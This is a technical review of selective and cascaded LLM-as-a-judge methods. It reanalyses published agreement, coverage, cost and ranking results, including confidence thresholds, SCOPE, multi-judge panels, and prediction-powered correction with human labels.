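Taking GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value fails because the model is overconfident. Its confidence score was at least 0.85 on 95% of the comparisons, so it rarely abstained. A threshold set without a margin brings agreement close to the target on average, but agreement falls short on about half of the splits.

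GPT-4-turbo without a margin answers about as many comparisons as the cascade. The cascade's coverage was 2.3 points higher on Arena, 0.3 points lower on Auto-J and 2 points lower on the TL;DR summaries. The cascade's advantages are therefore a higher success rate and a lower cost.

Some of the cascade's advantage probably comes from its confidence score. When Mistral-7B judged alone, no threshold was usable, even without a margin, yet in the cascade it met a stricter test and gave almost a quarter of the verdicts. The confidence score would explain this difference if the simpler rules used the plain probability of the verdict, which for Mistral-7B separated right from wrong verdicts no better than chance on AlpacaEval. With the cascade's score, Simulated Annotators, GPT-4-turbo alone might have answered more than 60.9%.

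### Success rates that don't match the averages

The cascade's success rates are hard to reconcile with its average agreement. If agreement varies by two points from split to split, a cascade that averages 80.2% should reach 80% in only just over half the splits. To succeed in 90% of them, it would need to average about 82.5%.

The threshold procedure should also usually put agreement a couple of points above the target, but the reported averages are only 0.2 to 0.8 points above it. With 500 calibration comparisons and 77.6% coverage, there are 388 verdicts to check. The binomial bound allows disagreement on only about 17% of them, so that the true disagreement rate is unlikely to exceed 20%.

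Either the average agreement was higher than reported, or fewer splits succeeded. In Jin and colleagues' rerun with newer open judges, at the same 85% target on Arena, one cascade succeeded in 90% of splits and the other in 74%, which doesn't settle the question. Agreement clearly rises on the answered subset, but the evidence that it reaches the target nine times out of ten is weaker than it looks in the table.

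### Accounting for 1,000 comparisons

The table below applies the published percentages to 1,000 Arena comparisons, with five prompts per judge and an 85% target for the cascade.

| | Agrees with the human vote | Disagrees | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on everything | 785 | 215 | 0 |
| Selective cascade | 542 | 90 | 368 |

Compared with GPT-4-turbo, the cascade gives 125 fewer verdicts that disagree with people, but also 243 fewer that agree. It corrects almost none of GPT-4-turbo's disagreements; most of them are among the 368 comparisons the cascade leaves unanswered. If GPT-4-turbo agrees with people as often as the cascade does on the other 632, it agrees with them on about 66% of the unanswered ones. If it agrees more often on those 632, as one would expect of a stronger model, its agreement on the unanswered comparisons must be lower than 66%.

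Abstaining on 368 comparisons chosen by confidence removed 125 disagreements, whereas abstaining on 368 at random would have removed about 79. Choosing by confidence lost about two agreeing verdicts for each disagreement avoided, compared with nearly four for random abstention.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens to the unanswered comparisons. Someone building training data from the verdicts may be happy to discard a third of the comparisons to get cleaner labels, but if every comparison needs a verdict, there are still 368 left to judge.

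### What people think of the unanswered comparisons

In new votes on 600 Arena comparisons, people agreed less with one another on the comparisons that Jung and colleagues' judges left unanswered. The voters were 21 online workers with university degrees who had passed a qualification test. The judges ran as a cascade with a 90% target.

Each comparison had three to five workers. Assuming that every comparison had three makes the majority's average share easier to interpret, because each majority is then either 100% or 67%. The assumption also roughly fits the variances that Jung and colleagues report.

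| | Unanswered | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Average majority share | 81.5% | 90.2% |
| All three workers agree | 44% | 71% |
| Two random workers agree | 63% | 80% |

The judges therefore abstained on many comparisons where people easily agreed. Human disagreement explains part of the abstention, and the judges' weakness or poor confidence scores explain the rest.

Two people agreed 80% of the time on the comparisons the cascade answered. By the calculation used earlier for MT-Bench, even a perfect judge could then agree with one person at most 89% of the time. The cascade's target was 90%. These two figures can't be compared exactly, because the workers and the Arena visitors were different people, but they suggest that little judge error is left to remove in the answered comparisons.

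If the unanswered comparisons go to a human reviewer who agrees with the original visitor about as often as two workers agree with each other (63%), the reviewer will match around 232 of the 368 votes. GPT-4-turbo would have matched up to 243. By this rough estimate, using one human reviewer doesn't improve agreement with the visitors. Several reviewers per comparison could establish what most people prefer, or that opinion is split, but would cost several times as much.

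### What the cascade costs

Jung and colleagues report that the cascade costs up to 40% less at the 85% target than running GPT-4-turbo with the *same number of prompts* on every comparison. In the next table, one unit is the cost of running GPT-4-turbo once on every comparison. The costs include only calls to OpenAI's models, so Mistral-7B counts as free.

| Prompts per judge | GPT-4-turbo on everything | Cascade | Saving | Cascade's coverage |
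|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 35% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.29 | 36% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 36% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.85 | 43% | 63.2% |

But the five-prompt cascade costs 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4-turbo once. Going from one prompt to five raises coverage by only 2.3 points and more than quadruples the cost, so the one-prompt cascade is the better choice for most purposes. It costs a third less than a single GPT-4-turbo pass, but it gives a verdict on only 61% of the comparisons, so each accepted verdict costs slightly more than one from GPT-4-turbo.

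Most of the money goes to comparisons that go unanswered. Per 1,000 comparisons, the five-prompt cascade gets about 150 verdicts from Mistral-7B and 372 from GPT-3.5. GPT-4-turbo judges the remaining 479 but is confident enough to give a verdict on only 111. Its calls cost about 2.4 of the 2.85 units, including 1.8 for the 368 comparisons on which it abstains.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the 78.5% saving that Jung and colleagues report for the cascade with GPT-4-turbo at the 80% target. That cascade costs 0.215 units and leaves 22.4% of comparisons unanswered. If GPT-4-turbo judged all of these before abstaining, they alone would cost 0.224 units, more than the reported total. The paper's introduction describes a similar run with 79.1% coverage, in which the cheaper judges gave 88.1% of the verdicts. GPT-4-turbo would then have judged about 303 of every 1,000 comparisons (the 209 left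 unanswered and about 94 that it decided), which limits the saving to about 70% before counting the cost of GPT-3.5. The reported figure could still be right if GPT-4-turbo often had no usable threshold, because there would then be no reason to call it.

### A cheap judge in front of GPT-6

Newer models also show savings of this kind. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a cheap commercial judge called JEV first, with GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. JEV returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6. The cascade averages JEV's probabilities over both orders of the answers and accepts JEV's verdict if its average probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise it accepts whatever verdict GPT-6 gives, so every comparison gets a verdict.

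On 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the cascade was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. Most of the saving came from the easier pairs. GPT-6 had to judge only 25% of the pairs on RewardBench, where the cascade cost 27% as much as GPT-6 alone, and 65% on JudgeBench, where it cost 67% as much.

A cheap first judge may save little money. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced JEV, the cascade cost 62% as much as GPT-6 on RewardBench and 98% as much on JudgeBench, because GPT-4.1 mini was rarely confident enough for its verdicts to stand.

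Li and colleagues also found that a safety margin helps. With about 100 labelled pairs and no margin, their cascade had a 45% risk of being more than two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. Adding a margin, by using the lower end of a confidence interval to set the threshold, cut that risk to about 5%.

The labels in both benchmarks mark one answer as better or correct, so these results are weak evidence about agreement with individual chat users. In a separate test on 200 open-ended chat responses, JEV had to detect false statements without a reference text. It matched the human labels barely more often than chance. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance level, so no confidence threshold could make it more reliable.

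### Auto-J, where people can call a tie

On Auto-J, whose human labels include ties, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 63.2% of the time when it judged every comparison. With 392 comparisons for calibration and three prompts per judge, the cascade met an 80% agreement target in 90.2% of splits, at 42.6% coverage. GPT-4-turbo with a no-margin threshold had 42.9% coverage but met the target in 56.5% of splits.

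Per 1,000 comparisons, GPT-4-turbo alone agrees with the labels on 632 and disagrees on 368. At exactly 80% agreement, the cascade agrees on about 341, disagrees on about 85, and leaves 574 unanswered.

The judges are very likely less confident when people see a tie. Suppose that 19% of the labels are ties and that GPT-4-turbo can answer only A or B, which would explain its low score. If the answered subset had the same share of ties, the judges could reach 80% only by picking the right winner in 99% of the other comparisons. It's much more likely that abstaining removed many of the ties.

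### SCOPE on MT-Bench and Arena

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with four open judges, on 2,000 comparisons each from MT-Bench and Arena. They left out ties and used half the comparisons for calibration. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people when it answered every comparison, and how many comparisons it answered when SCOPE's target was at most 10% disagreement.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, no abstention | MT-Bench coverage | Arena agreement, no abstention | Arena coverage |
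|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1% | 24.6% | 75.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.2% | 50.4% | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.3% | 50.2% | 78.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.5% | 54.3% | 80.2% | 58.3% |

On average, the judges disagreed with people on 9.7% to 9.9% of the comparisons they answered. To reach 90% agreement, they had to abstain on 42% to 75% of the comparisons. How often a judge agrees with people when it answers everything is a poor predictor of how many comparisons it can answer at that target. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B had agreement rates without abstention within about two points of Qwen2.5-7B's, but they answered more than twice as many comparisons at the target because their confidence scores better separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

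Coverage falls steeply as the target gets stricter. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B answers 95% of comparisons at a target of 20% disagreement, 79% at 15%, 54% at 10% and 7% at 5%. Disagreement among people can explain only part of this drop. In the earlier example, where people were unanimous on 58% of comparisons, a perfect judge could still answer 68% at the 5% target.

Judges often answer more comparisons with SCOPE than with a no-margin threshold, even though SCOPE's rule is slightly stricter. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B answers 24.6% of comparisons with SCOPE and 10.2% with the no-margin threshold. Badshah and colleagues used their two-order confidence score, BPE, with SCOPE, but only the plain probability with the no-margin threshold. The extra coverage must come from this difference, because with the same scores SCOPE's threshold could never be looser.

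Their comparison with Jung and colleagues' procedure has a similar problem. They report that the procedure reaches 17% to 23% coverage on MT-Bench, but they used the vote-counting version of Simulated Annotators, which has only three possible scores and so leaves few thresholds to choose from.

SCOPE's results also varied a lot between splits. For Skywork-Critic, the judge trained to compare answers, disagreement on Arena averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the results follow a bell curve, disagreement exceeded the 10% target in almost half of the splits. This doesn't break SCOPE's guarantee, which applies only on average, but a user with one calibration set has little better than an even chance of meeting the target.

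A few hundred calibration labels are enough to get most of the coverage. Llama-3.1-70B answered 43% of Arena comparisons with 50 labels, 56% with 200 and 58% with 1,000. Errors in the labels reduce coverage more. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the calibration labels at random, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on Arena fell from 58% to 33%, and when they reversed 10%, it fell to 6%. Coverage falls because SCOPE counts each reversed label as a mistake by the judge and abstains more to compensate.

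### Several judges on dialogue

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, tested whether several judges together can answer more comparisons than a single judge. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which contained emotional support, social chat over several sessions, and dialogues written for comprehension tests. Four open models wrote the next reply in each conversation. Three members of the research team compared every pair of replies, for 1,800 comparisons in all. The same four models served as the judges.

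Cheng and colleagues' 10% target differs from SCOPE's because they count wrong verdicts as a share of *all* comparisons, including the unanswered ones. A judge that answers 35% of comparisons and is wrong on 30% of those is wrong on about 10% of the total, so it roughly meets the target. Dividing their error rates by coverage gives the error rate on the answered comparisons, and subtracting that from 100% gives the agreement in the last column below, which excludes ties.

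| Conversations | Judge | Agreement on all comparisons | Coverage | Agreement on answered comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | One run | 87.3% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| Emotional support | Three runs, majority vote | 88.7% | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| Social chat | One run | 65.4% | 34.6% | 70.2% |
| Social chat | Three runs, majority vote | 73.2% | 49.5% | 80.4% |
| Comprehension | One run | 72.0% | 46.3% | 79.9% |
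| Comprehension | Three runs, majority vote | 75.5% | 56.6% | 85.5% |

The three runs use the same model with different prompts and random seeds. Voting raises coverage and agreement on all three kinds of conversation, but triples the cost. On social chat, a single run abstains on almost two thirds of comparisons and still disagrees with people on 30% of the rest, well above the 10% target. On emotional support, abstaining on 18.5% of comparisons raises a single run's agreement by only about one percentage point, because it would have agreed with people on about 82% of the comparisons it skipped.

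Three *different* models do worse if they share one threshold. Some models give probabilities close to 50% even when they are right, so they rarely reach a threshold that suits the others, and their votes count as abstentions. To fix this, Cheng and colleagues first find a separate threshold for each model, then multiply each threshold's margin above 50% by the same factor, chosen so that the panel meets the target. For example, a factor of 1.5 changes margins of 0.05 and 0.20 to 0.075 and 0.30. On social chat, this raised the mixed panel's coverage from 36% to 46%, still below the 49.5% from three runs of the strongest model.

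Even when judges are unanimous, they can be wrong about what people prefer. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a result from the team behind Arena: when twelve judges all gave the same verdict, it matched the human vote in only 60.6% of comparisons. That figure may count human ties as mismatches. If it does, and if visitors named no winner in about 26% of votes, as in 2023, the judges would have matched about 82% of the votes that named a winner. That is no better than GPT-4's agreement with Arena visitors in 2023, excluding ties.

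## Selective judging on new data, several candidates and rankings of assistants

A confidence threshold can still work on assistants that were not in the calibration set, provided the questions and voters stay the same. It is less safe on new kinds of question, and choosing among ten answers requires a different method. The usual purpose of judging is to rank assistants. A judge can rank them well even if it often disagrees with people about single comparisons, but if it abstains, the win rate it produces can be badly wrong even when all its verdicts are right. Human labels can correct the win rate, but a judge that is no more accurate than the assistant it grades can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

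### Assistants absent from the calibration set

A developer usually has human votes on existing assistants and wants to judge a new one. To imitate this, Jung and colleagues randomly split their Arena comparisons into two sets with no assistant in common. They chose the cascade's thresholds on one set, measured agreement on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Target | Agreement on answered comparisons | Coverage | Success rate |
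|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

Coverage at the 85% target was 63.2% with the same assistants in both sets, so changing the assistants lowers it by about eight points. Agreement still reaches the target on average. As in the matched test, though, the averages are so close to the targets that they are hard to reconcile with success rates above 90%.

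The change is mild, because the questions still come from visitors to the same website and the same kind of people vote on them. The assistants are also divided at random, so neither group is systematically newer or stronger. A real new assistant may be much closer in quality to its best rivals than the old ones were to each other, and GPT-4 agrees with people least on close comparisons. The threshold would still work if GPT-4's confidence fell along with its agreement, but a random division hardly tests whether it does.

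### New kinds of question

Afrin and Shihab (2026) made larger changes in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They asked 13 judges for the probability that a single answer was correct, in eight domains that included school mathematics, coding and summaries. They corrected each judge's probabilities using labels from one domain, then applied the correction to another, for 1,176 transfers in all.

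One of the corrections, Platt scaling, adjusts the log-odds of each score $s$ with two fitted numbers:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = a\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b$$

Temperature scaling fits only $a$ and leaves $b$ at zero. Afrin and Shihab counted a transfer as harmful if it increased the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes. The table covers their main 448 transfers, which used eight small judges.

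| Correction | Source of the labels | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | one other domain | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 items from the new domain | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | one other domain | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other domains | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 items from the new domain | 9% |

The two results in the paper's headline comparison, 34% and 9%, come from different formulas and different sources of labels. Using 16 new labels helps a lot with Platt scaling but makes little difference with temperature scaling, where the gap between 13% and 9% could easily be chance. Platt scaling probably works poorly in a new domain because $b$ moves every score up or down to fit how often answers were correct in the old one.

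The difference in how often answers are correct in the two domains was only weakly related to the harm from Platt scaling, so developers can't rely on it to spot trouble. The correlation was 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Unlabelled data can't establish whether scaling will do harm either. If a judge gives every answer in a new domain the same score, for example, the score alone doesn't reveal whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct, and any single probability is off by at least 25 points in one of the two cases.

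The audit is indirect evidence about chat judging because it used stated confidence and single answers labeled correct or incorrect. It also had only 24 test items per transfer. But a threshold, like these corrections, relies on a given score meaning about the same on new data as on old.

### Escalating to GPT-6 on new tasks

Li and colleagues tested a confidence threshold on new tasks in the JEV study. Their cheap judge, JEV, sends a pair of answers to GPT-6 Astra when its confidence is below the threshold. How often it must do so to stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy depends heavily on the task. JEV could judge every pair in RewardBench itself, but it needed a threshold of 0.8 on a set of factual answers and 0.99 on JudgeBench, where it sent 90% of the pairs to GPT-6.

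Li and colleagues then fixed a procedure in advance and ran it on two sets of pairs that were new to the study. For each set they used 100 labelled pairs to choose a threshold. With $d_i$ as the cascade's correctness minus GPT-6's on pair $i$ (−1, 0 or 1), a threshold had to satisfy

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \geq -0.02,$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The rule demands reasonable confidence that the cascade loses no more than two points to GPT-6. On the first set, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points in the sample. That could have meant a true loss of 4.3 points, so the rule chose 0.95 instead.

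| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 on knowledge, math, code and formatting | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| 170 new JudgeBench pairs | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 on both sets, mostly by calling GPT-6. The 0.9 threshold from the earlier benchmarks would have worked fairly well here, lowering overall accuracy by half a percentage point (three verdicts in 570) and cutting the relative cost from 76% to 62%.

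JEV's confident verdicts are less reliable when the worse answer is the more elaborately written one. Among verdicts to which JEV gave a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong on such pairs, compared with 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate.

JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 all did little better than chance at detecting false statements in chat responses when they had no reference text. They matched the human labels in 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the 200 cases, respectively, but their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. When they judged summaries with the source document available, all three matched the labels about 69% of the time.

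Incorrect labels may partly explain this. Li and colleagues rechecked short answers from the same benchmark and found that the evidence didn't support the labels for 24 of the 26 that both JEV and GPT-6 seemed to get wrong. Whatever the cause, a developer who reused a threshold of 0.9 from another task would probably accept many verdicts that were little better than guesses.

### Picking the best of several answers

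Developers often generate five, ten or twenty answers to a question and want the judge to pick the best. With two answers, the top answer's probability also determines its lead over the other, but with ten it doesn't. The top answer may have a probability of 0.40 and the second 0.38. In another set of ten, the top answer may have a probability of only 0.30 but a much larger lead, because the other nine have about 0.08 each.

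*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* attributes the resulting problems to this spreading of probability over more answers. That can only be part of the explanation. Judges' probabilities are also inaccurate, and errors matter more when the leading answers have similar probabilities. If the probabilities were accurate, people would choose the judge's top answer 40% of the time and its second 30%, and the highest probability would still be the right confidence score.

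To measure the damage, the paper tries 20 thresholds and counts how often a stricter one gives lower agreement than a looser one. This would happen for about 50% of threshold pairs if the confidence score were unrelated to agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on Arena data, it happened for 15% of pairs when there were five answers, 26% when there were ten and 37% when there were twenty.

The proposed repair has two steps.

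1. The judge ranks all the answers. The calibration set shows how long a shortlist has to be to contain the human favorite 90% of the time, for example the judge's top three.
2. The judge picks one answer from the shortlist if its lead over the next one reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The binomial procedure sets this threshold so that at most 10% of the accepted picks are wrong when the favorite is on the shortlist.

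Together the steps are meant to guarantee agreement of $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%. Multiplying the two figures requires the extra assumption that the shortlist misses the human favorite no more often among accepted picks than overall. Without that assumption, if the judge accepts 64% of cases, all the misses could be among the accepted cases and make up $0.10/0.64$, or 16%, of them. The guarantee would then be about 76%.

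The table shows the results on Arena data with ten answers per question and a target of 81%. Visitors to Arena compare only two answers at a time, so the researchers had to construct the sets of ten.

| Judge | Agreement, no abstention | Coverage, one step | Success rate, one step | Coverage, two steps | Success rate, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31% | 30% | 57.8% | 40% | 93.7% |
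| Qwen2.5-72B | 48% | 44% | 67.4% | 58% | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54% | 50% | 71.7% | 64% | 95.4% |

These success rates are hard to accept. As in Jin and colleagues' tests, a poor ordering of verdicts should have reduced coverage, not the success rate. The figures also conflict with one another. In the one-step test, Llama-3-8B's agreement averaged 78% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With that average and spread, at most half of the results could be above 81%, yet the reported success rate is 57.8%.

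The effect on the ordering is better evidence for the shortlist. Within the shortlist, even with twenty answers, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement was lower at the stricter threshold in only 3% of pairs of thresholds. Shortening the list alone can't produce this improvement, because the lead of the judge's first choice over its second is the same with or without the other answers. The judge's probabilities also have to be rescaled, or its scores recomputed, over the shortlisted answers.

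### How a judge with many errors can rank assistants well

Most people who use a judge want to know which assistant is better overall, and for that the errors on single comparisons can cancel out. Suppose people prefer an assistant in a share $w$ of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them with probability $a$, whichever assistant they prefer. The judge then gives the assistant a win rate of

$$aw + (1-a)(1-w) = (1-a) + (2a-1)w.$$

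With $a = 0.70$, a true win rate of 60% becomes 54%, and one of 70% becomes 58%. The differences shrink, but the order stays the same as long as $a$ is above one half. In the first case, the lead over an even split falls from 10 points to 4, so the judge needs about six times as many comparisons to establish it.

Errors that favor a particular assistant don't cancel out over many comparisons. If the judge adds five points to one assistant's win rate, that assistant will rank above any rival it actually trails by less than five points, and more comparisons will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

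*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* measured both levels on the same data. Five judges compared pairs of answers from nine assistants, using 4,000 Arena comparisons where a visitor had named a winner. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is the share of pairs of assistants that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine assistants make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.667 means that the rankings put six pairs in opposite orders. The first column of figures is an estimate from the judges' kappas and tie rates.

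| Judge | Agreement with single votes, without ties | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54% | 0.167 | 15 of 36 |
| Majority of the five | – | 0.778 | 4 of 36 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku disagreed with almost a third of the votes and still got nearly the whole ranking right. They also reached stable results with fewer verdicts than people did. On 22 of the 23 pairs of assistants where people had a clear preference, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the human favorite reliably, while eight of those pairs needed at least 50 human votes. Human votes vary with each visitor's taste, so they are noisier than the verdicts of a judge that stays close to the average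 preference.

More verdicts didn't always help the other three judges. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to settle on the human favorite in 8 of the 23 pairs and Luna failed in 16. Opus and Sonnet are much more capable models than Haiku, so their lower scores may reflect preferences that differ from those of Arena visitors rather than worse judgment.

One safeguard is to accept a conclusion about a pair of assistants only if judges from two companies reach it, and otherwise to abstain on that pair. Luna reached a statistically clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those conclusions were right. Requiring Haiku to agree left 8 conclusions, of which 7 were right. But Haiku alone was right on 22 of the 23 pairs, so accepting only the shared conclusions would have discarded most of its correct ones.

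GPT-4 has ranked assistants about as well as Opus and Sonnet have. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared each judge's ranking on 500 difficult Arena prompts with Arena's ranking. GPT-4 had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.667, and a panel of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R reached 0.778 at about an eighth of GPT-4-turbo's price. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, two places higher than Arena did.

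Both figures look low next to the correlation of 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues reported for AlpacaEval after correcting for length. Part of the difference comes from the statistic, since Kendall's tau is usually lower than the rank correlation they used. The choice of assistants also contributes. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a judge can easily reach a high correlation when the systems range widely in quality, even if it can't tell the best few apart.

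### What abstention does to a win rate

Suppose an assistant meets a rival on 1,000 questions. The judge answers 600 of the comparisons, and the assistant wins 90% of them. People would prefer it in only 30% of the 400 that the judge leaves unanswered. Its true win rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.66.$$

The win rate is 90% on the comparisons the judge answers but 66% on all comparisons, even if every verdict is right. A guarantee of agreement does not prevent this error, because it covers only the comparisons the judge answers.

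Such a gap can arise when an assistant's strengths are easier to judge than its weaknesses. For example, an assistant that writes complete, well-organized answers but makes subtle reasoning errors could win the comparisons where the judge is confident and lose many of the others.

The distortion can also reverse a ranking. If a second assistant wins 75% of 900 answered comparisons with the same rival and 65% of 100 unanswered ones, its true win rate is 74%. That makes it better than the first assistant, but on the answered comparisons it wins only 75%, while the first wins 90%. Counting each unanswered comparison as half a win makes the scores much closer, at 74% for the first assistant and 72.5% for the second, but still ranks the first assistant higher.

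Without information about the 400 unanswered comparisons, the first assistant's win rate could be anywhere from 54% (if it lost them all) to 94% (if it won them all). Jung and colleagues measured agreement and coverage but not win rates, so their tests don't show how large the distortion is on Arena.

### Sending the unanswered comparisons to people

The direct remedy is to have people judge the 400 unanswered comparisons. One vote per comparison is enough to estimate a win rate, because individual tastes average out over many comparisons.

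A random sample of the 400 unanswered comparisons may be enough. With 100 votes, the estimated win rate on those comparisons has a standard error of 4.6 points. Because they make up 40% of the total, this adds only 1.8 points of error to the overall win rate. Spreading 100 votes over all 1,000 comparisons and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 4.7 points.

This calculation assumes the judge is right on the comparisons it answered. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of them and every error favors the same assistant, the overall win rate is off by six points. Some of the human votes therefore have to be on answered comparisons, to check for this bias.

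### Choosing what experts should label

A judge can be uncertain about a comparison because it has too little information about what people prefer, or because that information shows that people are split. More labels help only in the first case, so when expert time is short, the comparisons on which the judge is least certain may not be the best ones to send to experts.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two by counting the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts an even split and its prediction counts as five labels. One new label favoring an answer moves the estimate for that answer from 50% to 58%. If ten people have already voted and also split evenly, the estimate rests on the equivalent of 15 labels, and one more moves it only to 53%. Both cases look equally uncertain, but a new label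 is more useful in the first.

Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how their answers would split, and each method then chose a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Choosing by the model's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, 83% more than the 8.2 removed by choosing by total uncertainty. But a simple rule that picked the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, which is too close to 15.0 for the difference to count as an advantage. For now the simple rule is the better choice, at least where the judge's ignorance is about equally high for every item.

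The judge's stated confidence did not help. In a second test, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the weighting, and 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost perfect.

Targeted labels also make win rates harder to calculate, because the selected comparisons are not a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by selecting each comparison with a known probability and weighting each vote by the inverse of that probability. For example, a vote on a comparison that had a 20% chance of selection counts five times.

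### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct the judge's average over many comparisons. The judge evaluates all $N$ comparisons, and people vote on a random sample of $n$. With $J$ as the judge's verdict and $H$ as the human vote (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), the estimated win rate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - J_j).$$

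If the judge prefers an assistant in 72% of 10,000 comparisons, but on 200 of them it prefers the assistant in 70% where people do in 64%, the 6-point difference is subtracted from 72% to give a corrected win rate of 66%. This works without knowing why the judge was too generous. If the judge abstains, the comparison can count as half a win, and the same correction removes, on average, any error this causes.

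A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than one based on the human votes alone. The ranking method in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimize the noise, and a weight of zero leaves only the human votes.

Rankings remain uncertain when only a few items are labelled. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) corrected judges on exam-style benchmarks with 5% of the items labelled. On a set of science questions, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, with an uncertainty range from 0.45 to 0.89.

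Another approach works backwards from the judge's error rates, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds into its estimates. In the simplest version, suppose the judge names an assistant the winner in 85% of the comparisons that people say it won and 25% of those they say it lost. If the judge's win rate for it is 61%, the true rate is

$$w = \frac{0.61 - 0.25}{0.85 - 0.25} = 0.60.$$

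This requires error rates that hold for the assistant in question. Rates measured on older assistants may not hold for it, for the same reasons that a threshold may not carry over.

Correcting a judge for a suspected cause of error is riskier than correcting it with human votes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of answer length from a judge's preferences. This helped on LLMBar, where length has little to do with which answer is right. But on a set of summaries, people scored longer ones higher, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

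### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the assistant it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This is usually the case at the frontier, where a new assistant may be better than every available judge.

A short calculation for answers that are either right or wrong shows where the half comes from. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, prediction-powered inference saves a share $\rho^2$ of the labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the assistant is right on a share $b$ of questions, with $b$ above one half, and the judge's verdicts are also right with probability $b$. The correlation is highest when all the judge's errors are correct answers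 that it rejects. Then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{2b-1}{2b}.$$

For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, the saving is at most 37.5%, so 625 labels with the judge's help can at best replace 1,000 without it. This limit approaches 50% only as the assistant's accuracy approaches 100%. Dorner and colleagues found savings below the limit in their experiments.

The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is much better than the assistant. If the assistant is right 60% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the same formula gives a saving of about 80%.

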